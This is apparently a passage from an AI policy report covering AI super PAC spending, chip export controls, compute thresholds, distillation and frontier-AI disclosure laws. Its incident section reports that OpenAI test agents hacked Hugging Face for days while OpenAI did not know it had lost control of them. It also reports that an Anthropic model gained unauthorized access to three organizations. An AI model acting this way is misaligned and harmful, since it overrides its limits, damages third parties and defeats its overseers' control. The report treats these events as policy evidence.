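| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-center group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
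| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

The Colorado figure comes from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), and the others come from Sataua. The sources' counts don't always agree. White puts the AI money for Graham at nearly $4.1 million. Sledge puts the two networks' spending on the Bores race at $21.3 million, about $2 million less than the total of Sataua's figures.

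Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI safety, and Leading the Future wanted to keep him out of Congress. He lost, but Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Even if the money did defeat Bores, it may not have changed how the district's representative will vote on AI.

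After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. By Sledge's count, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Their win rates are therefore almost meaningless, because a group that supports only safe candidates will win nearly every time without changing any results.

Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC network, claimed to have supported the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted 74 wins in 74 races where its candidate was the favorite, and 10 wins in 18 competitive ones. Suppose that favorites win 97 percent of the time without help and that each side has an even chance in competitive races. If Fairshake's money had no effect, it would then be expected to get about 81 wins in these 92 races, or 88 percent. It got 84, and the three extra wins could easily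 be luck.

Defeats don't prove that the money was useless either. Groups often spend most when their candidate is in trouble, and Republicans lost many close races in 2026 for reasons unrelated to AI. Graham's opponent used the AI money against her, calling her "Data Center Darline", but nobody knows how many votes this changed. To measure the effect, you would have to compare similar races with and without the spending, which is hard because every close Senate race has its own candidates and local issues.

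Money can also influence politicians without changing any election result. A legislator who expects millions in attack advertisements may decide not to sponsor a bill. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that this is why he donated to candidates who take AI risks seriously. White thinks the crypto industry's power in Congress depended on fear of such attacks, and that the industry's large losses in 2026 have weakened that power.

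Employees also have some power over the money. Curi reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. Few researchers could offset a sum like that with their own donations.

Researchers who want to donate to a campaign should first check whether the law allows it. Foreign citizens without permanent residence can't donate to American campaigns, which rules out many people in AI laboratories. Federal contractors can't donate to candidates or super PACs. Campaigns report the name and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200, so a journalist can find out within minutes which candidates a safety tester has funded. *Nature* lost a lot of trust by endorsing Biden, so a researcher who expects to testify to both parties may prefer not to donate.

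### Should the message change with the party in power?

Early in President Trump's second term, many AI policy groups began to describe their proposals as ways to beat China or secure American leadership. Leicht argued in *The Real Sycophancy Problem* that this would often backfire. Republican staff would see through a group that suddenly changed its language, and the group would lose its standing as a neutral expert without becoming a trusted ally. Democrats might then reject its proposals as Republican ones. Groups would also start discarding good ideas just because the current Congress disliked them.

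He added that groups that borrow slogans can end up helping policies they oppose. AI policy groups had talked for months about winning a race, and the administration used the same language to justify loosening chip export controls, against most of those groups' advice.

Leicht accepted that some proposals do fit a party's aims, such as protecting workers or national security, and thought groups should say so. He also conceded that his argument weakens if AI improves so quickly that only the next few years matter, because a group would then have little reason to protect its reputation with later governments. His warning about relying on one party looks right after November, since groups that tied themselves to Republicans now face a Democratic Congress. His claim that Republican staff see through new slogans is plausible but untested.

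Researchers have good reason to speak to each party's concerns, because legislators have limited time and need to know how a finding affects the things they care about. Cruz said he was working on catastrophic risks involving biological and nuclear threats, so a researcher who meets his staff can reasonably begin with her tests on biology. With a senator who worries about jobs, she might begin with what AI agents can do in an office. She hasn't misled either of them if both get the same findings and recommendation. To check, she can imagine the two offices comparing her memos. If either would feel deceived, she has changed more than the order of her findings.

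The Great American AI Act suggests that substantive changes to a bill can win support from the other party when slogans may not. Obernolte found a Democratic partner for a bill that combined preemption with audits. He and Trahan wrote that policy for such a powerful technology "can only be built to last if it’s written by both parties."

Others want a sharper contrast between the parties. Shaunna Thomas, who directs Guardrails Alliance, told Curi that Republican leaders were on the wrong side of public opinion on AI and that Democrats should step in "boldly". This approach could make AI a priority for one party, but the laws that party passes might be repealed once it loses its majority.

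The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offer a theory of such swings in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They argue that policy on most subjects stays stable for years while a small circle of officials, committees and interest groups controls it, but can change abruptly when new events or a new way of describing the problem draws in outsiders. Their main example is American nuclear power. A small group of officials and companies promoted it through the 1950s and 1960s, but lost control once critics turned public attention from cheap energy to safety.

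Party conflict is one way for an issue to move beyond a small circle, but policy can then swing repeatedly if each new government undoes the last one's work. Federal AI policy has already swung once, when Trump repealed Biden's executive order. The theory doesn't imply that stability is good, though. If companies dominate the small circle, a public fight may be the only way to get rules they dislike. Researchers who want to avoid party conflict should therefore ask which policy would remain without it. In late 2026, the result would be no binding federal law on frontier AI.

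## Pursuing national strategy through computing power: investment and restriction

Even without a new law, the US government shapes frontier AI through compute, as do its allies and rivals. A government can help its own companies get more compute, or it can limit how much others get. Compute is easier to control than ideas. An algorithm can be sent by email, but a large data center needs years of planning, as much electricity as a city, and chips that are mostly designed by one company, Nvidia, and made by another, Taiwan's TSMC.

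### What public investment is supposed to do

Supporters of public investment expect plentiful compute to bring economic growth. Local companies can train better models, serve more customers, and use the revenue to build more data centers, while other industries become more productive by using the models. Companies that can run more experiments should also find improvements first, which would give their country a lead.

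Governments can support investment in computing power with grants, tax credits or loans. They can approve buildings and power lines faster, or arrange the electricity supply. They can also pay for data centers themselves, usually for scientists and small companies that can't afford commercial prices.

The growth argument for building data centers is weaker in countries that import their chips. Suppose a British data center costs £10 billion, and £6 billion of that goes abroad for chips and servers before it opens. The owner will probably replace the chips within five or six years. Few people work in a data center once it is running. Britain gains much only if its companies and scientists use the compute for work they couldn't have done with compute rented abroad. Security is a separate reason to build at home, because a foreign government can cut off rented compute.

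### Five national programs

Most headline figures for these programs are promises, made in different years, and many mix public money with private.

| Place | Public support | Announced | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $39 billion in grants for chip factories (2022), plus tax credits | Stargate: $500 billion and 10 gigawatts, mostly private (2025) | Colossus 2, private: 946 megawatts for computing equipment (September 2026) |
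| China | Chip fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion (2024); AI fund of 60 billion yuan (2025) | Eight national computing hubs (2022) | About 15% of the AI supercomputer capacity in a 2025 count |
| European Union | €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories" (2025) | €200 billion, public and private; about 100,000 chips per gigafactory | JUPITER in Germany: about 24,000 chips (2025) |
| United Kingdom | Up to £2 billion for public compute by 2030 | At least 6 gigawatts of AI data centers by 2030 | Isambard-AI in Bristol: 5,448 chips (2025) |
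| United Arab Emirates | Capital and land through state-linked companies | 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi (2025) | First 200 megawatts due in 2026 |

The figure for Colossus 2 comes from *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026), which ranks it as the largest AI data center in operation. Colossus 2 has less than a fifth of the capacity planned for Abu Dhabi alone.

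The American government mostly leaves data centers to private companies and tries to make them easier to build. A July 2025 executive order sped up federal permits for projects that add more than 100 megawatts of demand and opened federal land to them. China's government directs more of the construction, and its main difficulty has been getting the finished data centers used. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80 percent of newly built computing resources stood idle, because local officials and inexperienced investors had built data centers that AI companies didn't want.

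The EU and the UK have built good supercomputers for scientists, but these are small by commercial standards. Britain also offers "AI Growth Zones", where developers get faster planning approval and help with grid connections. The Emirates have money, energy and space but need American permission to buy chips. In November 2025 the US authorized G42, the Emirati company building the campus, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, these would use about 70 megawatts. The full campus would need some 2.5 million chips, so the Emirati strategy depends on how strictly the US restricts chip exports.

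### What limits building

In November 2026, the International Energy Agency projected that data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*), up from about 485 in 2025 (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, 2026). The extra 515 terawatt-hours a year equal a constant draw of about 59 gigawatts, roughly that of sixty data centers the size of Colossus 2.

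The agency sees obstacles in both power supply and chip manufacturing. Developers wait a long time for grid connections and power equipment, and planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support. Manufacturers also can't make enough memory, or do enough of the packaging that joins memory to the processor. The agency expects that some planned projects will never be built.

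Chip supply is still growing quickly. Epoch AI (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, down from a factor of six in 2023.

When companies are already queuing for grid connections and chips, a subsidy may only help one buyer outbid another. In that case, governments would gain more by building power lines and speeding up permits than by giving grants. But a power line can take a decade to build, and the local moratoriums that American voters want would lengthen the wait.

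### Export controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets performance limits. A company must apply for a license to export a chip that exceeds them, and BIS consults other agencies before approving or refusing the application.

Licensing lets a government loosen its controls without changing the law. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US received 25 percent of the sales. Over the next six months BIS approved licenses for 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Of the approved chips, 272,000, or 31 percent, were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. The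 Defense Department now lists all four as Chinese military companies, though it added some of them only after BIS had approved the sales.

American approval did not guarantee that chips reached China. In May, the records still listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped". Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from the H200 and related chips in China, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s there. One analyst said sales were low because Beijing had not authorized the imports, so Chinese policy may have kept out more chips than American licensing did.

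Buyers evade the controls through front companies and resellers in third countries. In its license applications, Nvidia named two firms that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee called suspected "smuggling fronts". According to Inquisitr, reporters had found their offices empty. Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as low in every application. These ratings are weak protection because a seller has little reason to rate its own customer as a smuggling risk.

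### Checking where chips are and who uses them

In December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Tracking is supposed to catch such chips after they leave the United States. Nvidia now requires AI-focused cloud companies outside the US to install software that can track its processors for government audits.

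Inspectors can also check a chip's location by timing its replies. A server in a known place sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the answer reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, because the signal had to travel both ways. That distance rules out mainland China. A late answer proves much less, since a slow network could also delay it. Smugglers can disconnect the chip or try to steal its key, but an inspector can then ask the registered owner to produce the chip.

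Tracking a chip does not help if it stays in Malaysia while a Chinese company uses it over the internet. BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates to November 19. Under the rule, exporters need a license to supply advanced chips for data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. They also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day wait before the rule takes effect, so some duties may start later than others.

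Enforcing the rule requires knowing the customer behind each cloud account. A Chinese company could rent through a firm registered elsewhere, or spread its work over many providers so that none supplies a significant amount. Cloud companies will have to look for such evasion, even though they lose a customer whenever they find it. BIS enforces the rule, but BIS (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it.

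### The defense bill

Congress may soon turn much of this into law. On December 8 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defense bill, which contains three measures on chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. BIS already refuses to allow such sales, but a law would be harder to reverse than BIS policy, which an administration can change by itself, as Trump did with the H200. Faisal adds that Congress would get 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The act would also require licenses for remote access.

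The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.

The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to match American limits on sales of chipmaking machines to China. It would mainly affect ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. During negotiations, Congress softened a ban on servicing restricted machines already in China, so companies could still service them with American permission. ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China, which gives the Dutch government a reason to resist.

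The measures have support from both parties. Last year Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to have a similar bill dropped from the defense package. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the change since then to criticism of Huang and to an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia products and may have helped smuggle them into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Beijing denounced the measures in July as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

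The House could vote on the bill within days. Until both chambers pass it and the president signs it, the November rule and BIS's licensing decisions are American policy.

### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws use training compute to decide which models they cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission and take on extra duties, and the Commission can fine companies that don't comply. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

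Legislators like compute thresholds because a company can estimate its training compute before it starts, but can test a model's abilities only after training. A threshold of 10^26 operations also spares small developers, because few organizations could afford the chips to reach it. Doing so in 60 days would take about 48,000 H200 chips, assuming each can perform 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40 percent of that capacity.

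A developer could try to stay under a threshold by dividing its training into stages. Both laws address this by also counting later training of the same model. They have more difficulty with a company that trains a smaller model that uses more computation on each question, because computation after release doesn't add to training compute. Regulators also depend heavily on the developer's own figures.

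### International caps on training

A cap goes further than a threshold that triggers duties, because it forbids larger training runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless countries halt its development, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of those above 10^22. The United States and China would lead a coalition to register large groups of chips, inspect data centers and look for hidden ones. No government has agreed to such a cap, and *Pacing the Frontier* asks only for the means to slow down.

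Low caps are harder to verify than high ones. The 48,000 chips in the earlier example would draw about 70 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies. A run of 10^24 operations over the same 60 days needs only 480 chips, which would draw less than one megawatt and fit in an ordinary warehouse without being noticed. Inspectors would therefore have to account for chips from the factory onward, including the millions that companies have already bought.

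### Have export controls held China back?

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much AI compute China has. In a 2025 study of AI supercomputers, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found about 75 percent of the capacity in the United States and 15 percent in China. But they could identify only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners have good reason to hide theirs, so the true shares could be quite different.

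Estimates of smuggling are even less precise. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Smuggling alone could therefore have supplied enough chips in one year for a run of 10^26 operations.

China also makes its own chips. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its best chips in 2026, but each is less capable than an H200. The 879,868 chips that BIS approved would have added greatly to this supply. Beijing's reluctance to import them suggests that it would rather protect demand for Huawei's chips, even if Chinese AI companies have less compute in the meantime.

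Huang has long argued that export controls speed up this substitution, because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei and fund its improvement. That effect is probably real, but China had been trying to build its own chip industry for years before 2022 and would have continued anyway. The controls on chipmaking machines are meant to slow that effort, which is why the MATCH Act matters more over ten years than the 18-month ban does.

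In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The estimate compares only released models, and the leading American companies have stronger ones they haven't released, so the true gap may be longer.

A shortage of compute might, by itself, put Chinese developers about seven months behind. Suppose they have a fifth of the compute, learn of every improvement in algorithms immediately, and each year get six times as much from each chip as the year before. If their stock of chips also grows 2.5-fold a year, their effective compute grows 15-fold a year (6 × 2.5), and they make up a fivefold shortage in log 5 / log 15 ≈ 0.6 years. This matches Epoch AI's estimate, but partly by luck, because every input is rough and some improvements stay secret.

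The controls may therefore explain much of the gap, but we can't observe how China would have done without them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the policy's effect. But American companies had more experience, more investment and a head start, so there would have been some gap anyway.

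### Better algorithms

The hardest objection to restriction is that developers keep needing less compute for the same result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today will take only 10^25 after *t* years, where

6^t = 10, so t = log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years.

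That is about 15 months. An earlier estimate, from 2024, had the required compute halving more slowly, every eight months, which would give 27 months.

If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a cap of 10^24 operations would, in about two and a half years, permit a result that takes 10^26 operations today. For this reason, the draft treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms. That makes the treaty more consistent but much harder to enforce, because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips. A ban on publishing methods would also affect a great many researchers who have never trained a large model.

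Thresholds already have this problem. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4 that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If he counts operations as California's law does, some of the world's most capable models fall below the law's threshold. He also wrote that outsiders had usually overestimated Anthropic's training compute, so a regulator can't rely on outside estimates to catch a false report.

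Legislators could lower a threshold over time. To keep up with sixfold annual efficiency gains, a threshold of 10^26 would need to fall to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. It would then cover many more developers, including academic groups whose models are far behind the frontier by then. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its thresholds, which spares small developers but doesn't help the law cover efficient ones. A law can avoid this problem by also covering models that reach a certain score, much as Pachocki proposed for voluntary limits.

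The cost of using AI has fallen faster still. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the price of achieving a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. For example, the price of scoring 75 percent on one science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. These price drops also reflect competition and cheaper chips, so neither figure should replace the sixfold rate in the formula above.

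### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, discards the bad answers, and trains its own model to produce the good ones. This skips much of the expensive trial and error the stronger model needed to learn to solve such problems.

In 2025, DeepSeek measured the benefit of learning from a stronger model by training the same medium-sized open-weight model in two ways. Trial and error on problems with checkable answers brought it to 47 percent on a hard mathematics competition, while training on answers from DeepSeek's much stronger R1 model brought it to 72.6 percent. But DeepSeek concluded that going beyond what existing models can do may still require stronger base models and more of the expensive trial-and-error training.

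Chinese organizations use the output of leading American models to train their own AI systems. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes increasingly sophisticated methods for doing this, based on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company reports and other documents. An earlier Reuters report, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found military researchers doing the same.

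Sources disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap between American and Chinese models. One unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The documents show that distillation is common, but not how good the Chinese models would be without it.

Export controls don't cover a model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use those answers to build competing models, and can close accounts that send suspiciously many questions. But a determined developer will open many accounts or buy access through resellers. The companies could hide more of the reasoning behind each answer, but honest customers use that reasoning to check the model's work.

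### What compute still decides

Distillation requires a stronger model to copy, so it is much better for catching up than for taking the lead. Discovering new algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test many ideas at a realistic scale and most fail. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only a minority of this went to the final training runs of released models. Kaplan described how much algorithms had contributed but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

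*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that when algorithms improve, more developers can reach a given level of ability, but those with the most chips can use the same improvement to move further ahead. A fixed limit such as 10^26 operations therefore loses its meaning over time, but better algorithms don't shrink a fivefold advantage in chips.

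The same holds for using AI. Suppose two countries have equally good models, but one has enough chips to run five million AI agents and the other can run one million. If efficiency improves sixfold, they can run thirty million and six million. The first country can still do five times as much research, or check five times as much software for weaknesses before attackers find them.

Whether the ratio matters depends on the harm that a government wants to prevent. It probably matters a lot in a military or economic contest. But a terrorist group seeking help with a biological weapon would need only one copy of one sufficiently capable model, and as efficiency improves, almost anyone with a modest budget will eventually be able to get one. Restriction can only delay this, and the delay is useful if governments use it to build defenses such as vaccines and the screening of DNA orders.

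### The trajectories behind each strategy

A government that invests heavily in compute is betting that AI will keep improving with more of it and spread fast enough to earn back the money before the chips wear out. If progress stalled, the data centers could still run existing models, but perhaps not at prices that would repay the investors. The government is also assuming that people can control the systems built with that compute. If they can't, a public program to speed up AI would make things worse.

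Export controls are most useful if takeoff is fast. A seven-month lead matters little when hospitals and factories take ten years to adopt a technology, but it could matter a great deal if AI systems soon do most AI research and the leader's advantage compounds. If takeoff is slow, China has time to build its own chip industry, and American companies will have given up sales for a temporary lead. Slowing Chinese developers also does little for someone who worries mainly about losing control of AI if American developers run the same risk a few months earlier.

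Training caps make sense if AI becomes dangerous soon and only very large training runs can produce dangerous systems. If the danger comes later, after years of better algorithms, a laboratory may be able to build such a system with a few hundred chips. Thresholds that determine which models a law covers leave more room for error, because lawmakers can still amend a law that has covered the wrong models for a year but may not get a chance to correct a cap after it fails once.

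## Pursuing national strategy through open regulation

Governments that doubt they can control AI by tracking chips could instead let anyone develop it, including developers who publish their models, and rely on disclosure, testing and liability. This approach is sometimes called open regulation, but the term has no settled meaning. People also use it less precisely to mean light rules, rules that favor open-source software, or rules that officials draft in public.

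### How the parts fit together

Under open regulation, anyone can train a model or publish its weights (its trained parameters) without a license. Developers instead publish a safety plan that names the dangers they test for and the precautions they will take. Outsiders test the model and compare their results with the developer's. When something goes wrong, the developer reports it so that other companies can fix the same weakness. People who are harmed can sue, as can the government, using the plan and the reports as evidence. The prospect of paying damages for carelessness gives developers a reason to take care before release.

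If the safety tester's company had published a plan promising thirty days of testing, her nine-day test would have broken that promise. California could then seek a penalty, and state law would protect her from retaliation if she reported the violation. But if the plan promised only "appropriate testing", nine days might be enough. Open regulation mostly holds companies to their own promises, so it works best when customers, insurers or competitors push them to promise a lot.

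Liability also has a gap, because a developer can't pay more than it has. Suppose a small developer with $50 million in assets publishes a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the developer's expected bill is at most 1 percent of $50 million, or $500,000. Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer would charge for the risk, but California, New York and the EU don't require it. Courts would also have to decide how much to blame a developer when someone else has removed the model's safeguards.

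### The rules in California, New York and the EU

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law firm ZwillGen explains that some duties apply to every developer of a model above the law's compute threshold, and others only to "large" developers with yearly revenue over $500 million. Every covered developer must publish a short report with each new model, including details such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and manage models that they use only internally.

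New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, because she thought the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, signed in March, cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and delayed enforcement until January 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports. Unlike California's law, New York's still lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules, so the state can add detail without passing another law.

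The EU's AI Act covers many more models. Any provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test and secure them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control among the risks these providers must address.

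| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations | Over 10^26 training operations | All general-purpose models |
| Heaviest duties | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Systemic risk, presumed over 10^25 operations |
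| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a 3 percent penalty is $600 million, while one violation in California costs at most $1 million. If releasing a model a month early would earn the company an extra $100 million, the Californian penalty alone won't deter it, though bad publicity or a lawsuit might.

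The EU exempts developers from most of the documentation requirements if they publish a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source license. They still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, so the most powerful open-weight models carry the same duties as closed ones. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a license doesn't qualify if it requires large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

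In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028, but left the duties for general-purpose models in place. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its enforcement powers began.

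### How the California Report reached law

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom consulted a group led by Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, and two others. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the group published in June 2025, starts from a shortage of information. AI companies know far more about their models than anyone else, and they have no shared norms about what to publish. A government that waits for proof of harm may act too late, but it can't write good detailed rules for dangers it can't measure.

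Bommasani and colleagues propose requiring companies to disclose information first, then using it to write better rules. One of their historical examples is the tobacco industry, which had evidence of the dangers of smoking long before admitting it, and independent research had to bring that evidence out. Under their "trust but verify" approach, companies would publish their safety practices and others would check them. They recommend protecting whistleblowers, giving outside evaluators legal protection, and setting up a system for reporting harm after release.

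They didn't argue for or against any bill, which kept them close to Pielke's honest broker, but their eight principles mostly favor disclosure and are hardly a neutral list of options. Three weeks later, State Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, then a narrower bill, to follow their advice. He credited the group in the full title of his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Expert advice rarely becomes law this directly, and it probably helped that the governor who had to sign the bill had asked for the advice.

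The final law includes the disclosure duties, incident reports and whistleblower protections, but fewer of the verification measures. Large developers must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any, and the law gives evaluators no protection from lawsuits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

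*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), defends the law as a first step that generates evidence, and notes that the law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. It also recommends that California build capacity for outside evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Because Singer helped propose this approach in the California Report, his requests for changes are more persuasive than his praise.

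### The first serious incident

These laws faced their first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's test models hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hundreds of AI agents took part over about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI has said it didn't know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it days later.

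California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law therefore leaves out many of the near misses that would teach regulators the most. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because crashes are too rare to learn from quickly, and AI regulators have even fewer disasters to study. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

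The liability part of open regulation moved faster than the disclosure part. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He alleges that the company removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If Bonta wins, companies will have a strong new reason to contain their test models, regardless of what SB 53 requires.

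European officials had trouble too. The European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report this time but may not next time. The AI Office then questioned OpenAI. It also questioned Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations. Both incidents happened during tests, and the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a resulting dispute over whether the AI Office can do much more.

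The Commission also has to find the staff. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 people when enforcement began. They have to evaluate the models of companies that employ thousands.

### The case for openness

Open-weight models make it easier to compete with the leading companies. A startup can download a good model, adapt it to a narrow job and run it on rented chips, without paying the original developer or asking its permission. This also limits what the leading companies can charge.

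Published weights also help outsiders scrutinize AI models. Researchers who use a closed model through a website see only its answers, and the company can change the model or close their accounts at any time. With the weights, they can study the model's internal workings, repeat each other's experiments on the same version, and test how easily someone can remove its safeguards. But most open-weight developers keep their training data private.

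The argument about power is partly right. Openness spreads the power to use existing models much more widely than the power to build new ones. If only three companies have the best models, they and their governments can decide who may use them, and for what. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using it after the developer raises its prices or goes bankrupt. But only developers with a great deal of compute can train the next model, and they can stop publishing their models whenever they like.

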